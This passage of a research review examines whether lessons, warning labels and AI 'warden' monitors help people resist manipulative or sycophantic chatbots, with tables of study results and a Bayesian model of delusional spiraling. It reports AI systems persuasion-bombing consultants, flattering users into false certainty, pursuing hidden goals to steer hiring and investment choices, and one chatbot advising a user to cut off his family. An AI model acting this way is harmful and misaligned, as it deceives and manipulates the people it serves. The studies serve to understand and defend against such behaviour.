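| Malicious request | Any payment | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel booking | Choosing a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

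### What an odds ratio of 0.58 means

Fan and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.58 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.99) after adjusting for the scenario and for people's education, trust in AI and experience. The odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded.

Suppose an AI persuades 50 out of 100 people who have had no lesson, which is odds of 1. The lesson multiplies those odds by 0.58, so the AI would persuade about 37 out of 100 people who had the lesson. The odds fall by 42 per cent, but the number of people persuaded falls by only about a quarter. At the ends of the interval, the AI would persuade 25 people or just under 50, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

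The p-value was 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. It was 0.053 in another analysis that also included people's AI literacy and trust after the lesson. The simple difference of 11 percentage points between the groups could also be due to chance, as could the difference within each scenario. Fan and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, and persuasion fell in all three scenarios, which counts in the tutorial's favour. But if only a few people had chosen differently, the main result's p-value would have been above 0.05.

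The conversation followed within minutes of the tutorial, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The tutorial was also closer to the conversation in content than "a lesson in how AI works" suggests. Four of its nine tasks were about persuasion or manipulation. People learned that LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details, then talked with an AI that had instructions to persuade them and access to their personal details. People who had learned only how LLMs predict the next word might not have become any harder to persuade.

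The control video covered a different subject from LLMimic and gave people nothing to do, so the experiment cannot show which part of the tutorial helped. LLMimic might have worked mainly as a long version of Orchinik and Rand's 60-word warning. Researchers could test this by comparing the full tutorial with that warning and with a version that leaves out the persuasion tasks.

People's own reports do not explain the effect. Those who used LLMimic rated their AI literacy higher than those who did not (55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The two groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they could notice and prevent AI's influence on their decisions. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

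### More resistant or more discerning?

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may build general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. The share of people who gave money fell by about as much for the charity (6.7 points) as for the malicious request (6.2 points). This comparison may slightly understate the tutorial's effect on malicious persuasion, because everyone in that scenario had read that the AI might try to get their money and that they should be cautious, which left the tutorial less to add.

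The amounts people gave are a more hopeful sign. Among those who paid anything, people who had used LLMimic gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 vs. $62.54) and less to the manipulator ($43.18 vs. $60.82). If refusals count as zero, the charity's average was about $50 with the tutorial and $47 without it, and the manipulator's was about $11 with it and $20 without it. But the money wasn't real, and only 11 people in each group paid the manipulator.

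Fan and colleagues classed the hotel adviser as ethical, and they also see a sign of discernment in its ratings, because people who had used LLMimic rated it higher for truthfulness and social responsibility. However, the truthfulness question was whether people had enough information to decide, and the social responsibility question was about their attitude to AI persuasion in general. The adviser also had instructions to push particular hotels and encourage people to spend more than they had planned, so a better opinion of it does not clearly show better judgement.

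### When ChatGPT is right half the time

Decisions about donations and hotels have no correct answer, so researchers need other tasks to test whether a lesson helps people judge AI better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this discernment "appropriate reliance", which means accepting an AI's helpful advice and rejecting the rest.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short AI literacy text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

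The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong in four cases. For each puzzle, they could use ChatGPT's solution or choose from four other answers.

| Group | Accepted ChatGPT's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| AI literacy lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

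The lesson did not reliably reduce how often students accepted wrong answers. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13. But students who had the lesson rejected 36.8 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19.1 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Discernment (last column) was lower in the lesson group, but Puppart and Aru did not test that difference and it could easily be due to chance.

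Distrust was also of limited use when ChatGPT was wrong. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but found the right one in only 22 of those times, or 32 per cent. Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25 per cent. Students also had to be able to solve the puzzle to benefit from doubting ChatGPT.

The lesson did not make students think for longer either. Those who took more time accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should cover LLMs' strengths as well as their faults. The students who took the lesson did not report learning more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group did, perhaps because they already knew about them.

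Other research on short lessons is mixed. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, but they note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems instead of LLMs. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an image-classification experiment in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice tended to make their performance worse.

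The results for LLMimic and the Estonian lesson do not necessarily conflict. People can resist a request for money by saying no, but they have to find the mistakes to reject only the wrong solutions. Both lessons may have made people less willing to go along with an AI, which would count as success in the first test but would also lead people to reject correct solutions in the second.

### Practising with a chatbot

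Lessons may do more when people practise using an AI instead of just reading about one. In the French study *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers. They also predicted whether a question would get a useful reply, asked it, and then improved it or asked another.

Two days later, these pupils and a control group worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of the questions left out information the chatbot needed. The final sample was 116 pupils.

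| Behaviour or result | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested question that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a question that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. They had practised on other subjects, so they had transferred a way of working to science problems. Pupils' opinions of AI and of their own thinking skills did not predict their behaviour or their marks.

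The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who remained may have been more conscientious. The chatbot gave poor answers because the questions were incomplete, so pupils could get better answers by asking better questions. That would not necessarily help against an adviser with a hidden aim, and this chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone.

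Practical advice had less effect on results in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026). Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and made a final decision. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it. Everyone learned that AI tends to agree with users. One group then received general advice on writing prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

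After the second kind of lesson, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrongly chosen items in exactly the same positions as the user had. But it was about as likely as before to include those items somewhere in its recommendations, and people's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment cannot show whether either lesson is better than none.

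People might also learn when not to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems but not about less risky ones, which is more selective than a general loss of trust. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask the riskier questions was 2.42 after the animation, compared with 3.12 in the control group. However, the researchers measured only what people intended to do, and people may act differently when they have a worrying symptom.

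### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

A lesson could backfire if it made people overconfident about handling AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those with more AI literacy overestimated the most. But these people already differed in what they knew about AI, so the result does not show that teaching causes overconfidence. Confident people may instead be more likely to learn about AI.

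The experiments with lessons provide more direct evidence and show no sign of this problem. Puppart and Aru asked students after each puzzle how sure they were of their answer. Average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 with the lesson and 3.67 without it. People who used LLMimic were no more certain than the control group that they could stop AI from influencing them. Both lessons lasted only minutes, though, and a longer course might affect confidence more.

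### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Professionals might seem better placed than students to catch an AI's mistakes, since checking analysis is part of their job. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

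When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, new logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. One reply apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

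The transcripts are good evidence that asking GPT-4 to justify itself could produce more persuasion instead of a correction, but they do not show how much of that persuasion worked. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare participants' final decisions with those of a control group that received the same recommendation and facts without the extra rhetoric.

Without such a comparison, it is also unclear whether the challenges caused the escalation. GPT-4's replies might have become more elaborate in any long conversation, or consultants might have pressed hardest on questions that would have drawn elaborate replies anyway. Randomly assigning some consultants to challenge an answer and others to ask a neutral follow-up would help separate these explanations. The study didn't compare trained with untrained consultants either.

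Accounts differ even on how many people were studied. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to check GPT-4's answers, so they may have been part of a larger group. If so, the findings apply to people who chose to challenge the AI, who may have differed from those who did not.

Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business case had a single correct answer. If a recommendation is reasonable, a good human analyst would also defend it with further evidence. Downes also points out that the researchers used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may respond differently to being challenged.

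The researchers recommend training employees to recognise persuasive tactics, asking the AI for neutral, academic answers, and checking facts outside the chat. They did not test this advice. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is a reason to doubt the first recommendation, because one group noticed manipulation more often than another but made harmful choices about as often. Checking facts outside the chat is more promising because GPT-4 cannot respond to a consultant's doubts with more rhetoric while the consultant is reading the company's accounts.

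Challenging everything can also backfire. BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reported from an experiment with generative AI that people's efforts to improve the AI's output could make it worse on tasks that suited the AI. As with the Estonian students, people need to know which answers to doubt. Neither an AI's firmness under criticism nor its agreement with users is a reliable sign that an answer is right. GPT-4 held to its conclusions when consultants objected, while GPT-4o repeated many of its users' mistakes in the survival tasks.

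### Learning from being fooled

Komissarov proposes teaching people through encounters with AI's failures to develop this kind of selective doubt. He compares telling students that AI invents facts to the supportive essays that gave little protection in McGuire's experiments. He expects students to learn more from being caught out themselves, for example by handing in work with an invented reference.

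He describes learners going through three phases. They are enthusiastic at first, then become disillusioned when a mistake harms them, and finally learn which answers to accept, which to check and which to take to an expert. His courses include practice in sorting tasks by risk. A birthday poem is low risk, for example, while a clause in a legal contract is high risk and needs an expert.

Komissarov says his students tended to follow this path, but these are informal impressions from teaching, with no control group or measured results. The Estonian lesson did not test his idea, because its students only saw screenshots of mistakes and had not been fooled by them.

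Some learners might also get stuck in the second phase. Puppart and Aru cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when it is right. To test the proposal, researchers could let an AI mislead one randomly chosen group of students and then reveal the mistake, while another group only reads about the same mistake. Some weeks later, both groups would use an AI that gives some right and some wrong answers, in an ordinary assignment not described as a test.

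## Warning people about AI that agrees with them

Komissarov expects learners to start doubting AI when one of its mistakes harms them. People get fewer such lessons from sycophantic AI. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot and is told they behaved reasonably may be pleased with the advice and never find out that it was bad.

Resisting AI that agrees with people is also a different task. Like inoculation, warnings about AI that argues against people encourage them to defend what they already think. A chatbot that agrees with its users gives them no opposing message to argue with, so to resist it they have to think of objections to their own opinion just after hearing that it is right. Debiasing training should suit this problem better, since it teaches people to look for evidence against their own ideas, but researchers have mostly tested labels.

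### When the chatbot takes the user's side

An AI can flatter people even while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user but approves of their behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. Across 11 leading models, they found that AI approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the site's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

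The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from such posts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. Afterwards they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

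| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who read an approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

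In the second experiment, AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them. Participants who believed the adviser was an AI trusted it less, rating its integrity about one point lower and its competence about half a point lower, and were less inclined to ask it for advice again. Yet the approving reply affected their judgement of themselves about as much as it affected the other group's, with no detectable difference.

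This warning was weak because it did not mention flattery. In the experiment, the approving reply had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so a label that made the adviser seem less objective might help. But people judged objectivity after reading the reply, and some may have called it objective because they liked its verdict.

All three experiments compared approval with criticism, so the differences in the table combine the effects of both and don't show how people would have judged themselves without advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took these as approval too. A related project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included an impartial AI that presented several perspectives, but it was mainly about how people came to feel about talking to other people.

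### Flattering advice that moved people the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice and reached a more reassuring conclusion. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owed or whether to support a public policy. In one, they could send a stranger some of their $3, knowing that the amount sent would double but might get lost.

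Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending a substantial amount. For some decisions they then chose straight away, and for others they first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If flattery pushes people towards extremes, this gap should grow.

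| Before the final choice | Share of the AI's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still reduced the gap by about a fifth. People seem to have used the information in its answers, because the gap shrank more when the AI gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved slightly. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this benefit disappeared, but people did not end up detectably further apart than if they had talked to no one.

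Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know roughly how agreeable chatbots are and allow for it, so flattery distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they are used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less.

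The two sets of results can both be right. An adviser who sides with the user on six points out of ten still argues against them on four, whereas Cheng's sycophantic chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified throughout. The topics also differed. People can usually accept advice about tax or investment without thinking worse of themselves, but the question of who was to blame for a quarrel concerns their own character. Finally, a chatbot can leave someone no more convinced than they would have been alone, but much more convinced than after honest criticism.

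Research on politics also suggests that the degree of flattery matters. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarising issues, but models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. The same research also found an effect on self-image, which PsyPost reported under the headline *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

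People can correct for an AI's sycophancy only if they notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2025) gave novices problems to solve with a highly sycophantic AI. The novices' results suffered, but most did not notice the sycophancy.

### Three labels on a flattering chatbot

The direct test of a warning is Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The final sample was 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. The conversation lasted eight turns. A quarter of the participants, chosen at random, saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat from beginning to end:

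- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label warned that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third label repeated that warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference from people who saw no label, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals for the two measures of influence.

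| Measure | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | None detected | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | None detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | None detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | None detected | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | None detected | None detected | None detected |
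| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic label, the kind that recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect. The other two labels made people think less of the chatbot, but people who saw them felt about as justified in their behaviour as people who saw no label, and were about as willing to apologise or change. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

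The gap between perception and influence is less clear-cut than this suggests. The label that mentioned harms lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, but only the first was statistically significant. All the changes were also small, and a warning that barely lowers people's trust would be unlikely to have a large effect on their judgement, even if trust and judgement were closely connected.

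The researchers had also decided in advance that the smallest improvement that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations, and that they would count a label as ineffective if the interval excluded a benefit of that size. By this standard, the label that mentioned harms was ineffective on making amends. The experiment did not rule out a modest benefit from the shorter sycophancy label on that measure, or from either label on feeling in the right.

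The evidence does rule out a large effect from a label. In the earlier live conversations, judgements after approval and after criticism differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, based on the interval that Cheng and colleagues report. Even the most favourable figure for a label, 0.20, is about a third of that.

The experiment also could not show whether a label improves discernment, because some participants may have been in the right and nobody heard the other side of their stories. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so researchers would have to put the same label on an AI that gives balanced advice to find out whether the warning makes people dismiss deserved support.

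### Why the labels may have done so little

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a label changes people's considered opinion of the AI, while flattery works through their feelings. Participants who read that the chatbot might wrongly validate them felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. Earlier research also found that flattery between people influences behaviour even when the recipient recognises it as insincere. If this explanation is right, a more strongly worded label would not help much.

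People may also have thought the warning did not apply to them. They may have accepted that chatbots flatter users but assumed that in their own case the chatbot was correct. Psychologists call this pattern the third-person effect, in which people believe that a message influences others more than themselves. A demonstration might get round this problem. Someone could describe a quarrel to a chatbot, then describe it again from the other person's point of view, and see whether it approves of both sides.

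The last explanation is that a label may make people wrongly think they understand how the AI works, which could lead them to rely on it more. The evidence for this is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Puppart and Aru's experiment, among others, but the lesson in that experiment did not make the Estonian students rely on ChatGPT more. It had no reliable effect on how often they accepted wrong answers, and it led them to reject more correct ones. In the banner experiment, too, people who saw the more explicit labels were less inclined to use the chatbot again.

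No study has tested the three explanations against each other. Researchers could begin by comparing a general label with a demonstration based on the user's own conflict, and measuring whether the demonstration also changes how much people feel understood.

### Politics, and the difference between a label and a lesson

Warning labels also seem to have failed in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), Marvel and Ju found that the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in these discussions. Overconfidence is useful to measure because someone who already agrees with the chatbot may become surer of their opinion without changing it.

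A warning label is closer to forewarning than to the inoculation that Marvel and Ju's title refers to. A full inoculation lesson against sycophancy might show learners a flattering reply to a bad plan, point out what the AI left out, and ask them to supply it. The failure of a label is not evidence that such a lesson would fail.

The lesson in the survival-ranking experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues came closer to this by teaching people to keep their assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism. But it improved the accuracy of their final rankings no more than general prompting advice did.

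Some evidence suggests that such prompting habits can change what the AI says. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models became more sycophantic as users expressed more certainty. "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe", and a plain statement drew less than either. Models were also more sycophantic about hobbies and social relationships than about medical or mental health topics. The student with the supplement could therefore ask whether it improves sleep, without mentioning that it seems to be working. This makes the AI less likely to flatter the student but does not make the student better at resisting flattery.

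### How a careful reasoner can be misled

A few people have become certain of bizarre ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to hold their beliefs.

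It would be natural to blame poor reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly. The user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence justifies. In their example, she starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

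1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time and otherwise says that they are safe.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
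4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

Suppose the chatbot reports a sign that vaccines are dangerous. Such a sign would turn up with probability 3/5 if they were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe, so it is 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If it reports a sign of safety instead, she divides those odds by 1.5.

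The user's belief depends on the number of net confirmations, which is reports of danger minus reports of safety. The table shows their effect on a user who starts with even odds.

| Net confirmations | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | User's belief that they are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60.0% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
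| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues treat 99 per cent confidence in a false belief as the point at which someone might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination. Twelve net confirmations are enough to pass that point, although each is only weak evidence.

An impartial chatbot would seldom get her there, because three in every five of its reports would point to safety. The chance that reports of danger would ever outnumber reports of safety by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 per cent. With a sycophantic chatbot, each confirmation makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, and so to receive another confirmation.

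The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the falsehood and the other half became certain of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice early on.

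### What changes when the user knows

The researchers then gave the user the kind of knowledge an awareness campaign might provide. This informed user understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but does not know how often this one is sycophantic. She has to work out from the same conversation both whether vaccines are dangerous and how far she can rely on the chatbot.

If she knew that half of the replies were sycophantic, she would give agreement less weight. After saying that vaccines are dangerous, she would expect a confirming reply 80 per cent of the time if she were right and 70 per cent of the time if she were wrong. A confirmation would then multiply her odds by only 8/7, or about 1.14, and she would need 35 in a row to pass 99 per cent. A reply that contradicted her would keep its full weight, because it could not be sycophantic.

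In the simulations, informed users became falsely certain much less often than trusting users at every level of sycophancy. But when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, informed users still became falsely certain more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Repeated agreement can mean that the chatbot is flattering the user or that the user is right, and chance sometimes makes the second explanation look more likely. When 60 per cent or more of the replies were sycophantic, the risk fell because the flattery became obvious.

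The remaining risk is small. The informed user has a correct picture of how the chatbot works, so when she is 99 per cent sure of something she should rarely be wrong. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach that degree of false certainty in at most about 1 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very slight increase in risk would affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

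Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence also reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. A flattering chatbot can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. When vaccines are safe, the chance that at least one piece points to danger is 1 minus (3/5 × 3/5), or 64 per cent, so the chatbot can use true evidence to confirm the user's mistaken fear in almost two-thirds of the rounds in which she expresses it.

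These selected facts were more dangerous to the informed user than made-up claims. A chatbot that makes things up can agree with her every time, which reveals that it is flattering her. A chatbot that flatters her using only facts agrees with her mistaken fear of vaccines 64 per cent of the time. If vaccines really were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would agree with her 60 per cent of the time, so she would need a great many replies to tell the two apart.

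She could expose the factual flatterer sooner by arguing the other side. When she says that vaccines are safe, it agrees 84 per cent of the time. If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would agree only 40 per cent of the time. But she argues that side less often as her fear grows. A course could teach people the habit of deliberately putting both opinions to a chatbot, though Chandra and colleagues did not include this in their model.

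The informed user resembles the people in the decision experiment, who seemed to make allowances for flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own model, users who correctly anticipate how sycophantic a chatbot is can recover the information in its answers. Both models imply that people need to know how reliable a particular chatbot's agreement is. A banner saying that it may agree with them when they are wrong does not show whether this happens in one reply out of ten or nine out of ten.

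### How far the model applies to real people

Chandra and colleagues ran simulations, so their results show what could happen under certain assumptions, not how often it does. They chose the numbers for convenience and plausibility. Users who start out more confident of the truth, or who need more than 99 per cent certainty to act, are less likely to be misled, although the researchers say the overall pattern stays the same.

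The user also states an opinion in every round and never gets tired, changes the subject or leaves. All the evidence is equally strong, so no single fact can settle the question. In reality, a user might come across one large trial that outweighs a hundred anecdotes. Real conversations about everyday decisions are also usually much shorter than 100 rounds. Those in the decision experiment had about nine messages, counting both sides.

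The researchers describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This limit applies to people who learn about the question only from the chatbot and take its evidence seriously. Someone who ignored the chatbot would never spiral, however badly they reasoned. Real people can also fail in ways the model leaves out. In the studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some users noticed the flattery and welcomed it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

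The model's most important assumption is that the user hears from nobody else. Talking to a doctor, or to a friend who disagreed, would bring in evidence that the chatbot had not selected and could interrupt the loop. The model therefore describes the danger better for people who have stopped talking to anyone else. Torres had cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

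## A second AI or a verification tool during the conversation

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model was at risk partly because she heard only from the chatbot. A friend reading along could have pointed out what the chatbot was doing, and several research teams have built software to do this. Unlike a fixed banner, the software responds to what the chatbot has just written.

### A private adviser for four decisions

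The warden in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary LLM that reads each message from an AI assistant and then either stays silent or sends the user a short private note. It cannot see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the notes.

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions and discussed each with an AI assistant for 9 to 11 turns. They chose which of two candidates to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, whether to pitch a bold or a safe plan to a board, and which of three simulated funds to invest in. Two of each person's assistants, picked at random, were honest. The other two had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. Only some participants had a warden, a second AI that was present throughout and ran on an older and weaker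 model than the manipulative assistants did.

| Decision | Fall in the manipulative assistant's success with a warden |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points |
| File access | 39 points |
| Board pitch | 38 points |
| Hiring | 19 points (could be due to chance) |
| All four | 35 points, from 65.4% to 30.4% |

Some participants in the remaining 30 per cent may have preferred that option anyway. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of having a warden at all from the effects of its alerts and its advice. In one investment conversation, the warden told the participant to stick to their own calculations because these gave the mathematically best choice. That participant received help with the decision as well as a warning about the broker.

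### When the warden suspects an honest assistant

Among people talking to honest assistants, the share who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. The drop was mainly in hiring and investment decisions.

In the hiring decision, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. For example, it warned one participant that the assistant was raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference for that person. A manipulator might do this, but a good colleague who had spotted a problem would do it too.

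In the investment task, participants were supposed to maximise their returns, and the honest assistant favoured the fund with the best expected return. Some participants were already drawn to the fund whose worst outcome was least bad. The warden encouraged this caution and treated the assistant's focus on expected returns as a possible sign of manipulation. By contrast, when a dishonest broker pushed a different fund, a warden defended choosing by expected return.

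The other two decisions were less worrying. People who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file it needed. In the board pitch, the warden made people with an honest assistant more likely to choose the better plan.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how many assistants are manipulative. In the experiment, half were manipulative. The table applies the average results to 1,000 conversations.

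| Share of assistants that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 43 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 5% | 18 | 82 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this warden is worth having only when at least one assistant in five is manipulative. The true threshold could be quite different, because the 8.6-point figure comes from only 240 conversations and being cheated may be far worse than being slightly too careful. But a warden that runs constantly alongside a mostly honest chatbot would need to raise far fewer false alarms than this one did.

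### A briefing beforehand or an alert at the time

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared live help with a short lesson. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. On ten scripted turns, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that was more expensive and rated lower than the alternative. After each attempt, participants made a choice.

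One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing beforehand on the five kinds of manipulation, and one of these also had to write an example. For the last two groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

People went along with the steering 71.7 per cent of the time without help, 53.7 per cent with alerts they could dismiss, and 63.0 per cent with alerts they had to answer. The last figure did not differ reliably from either of the other two. Neither briefing reliably reduced how often people went along with the steering.

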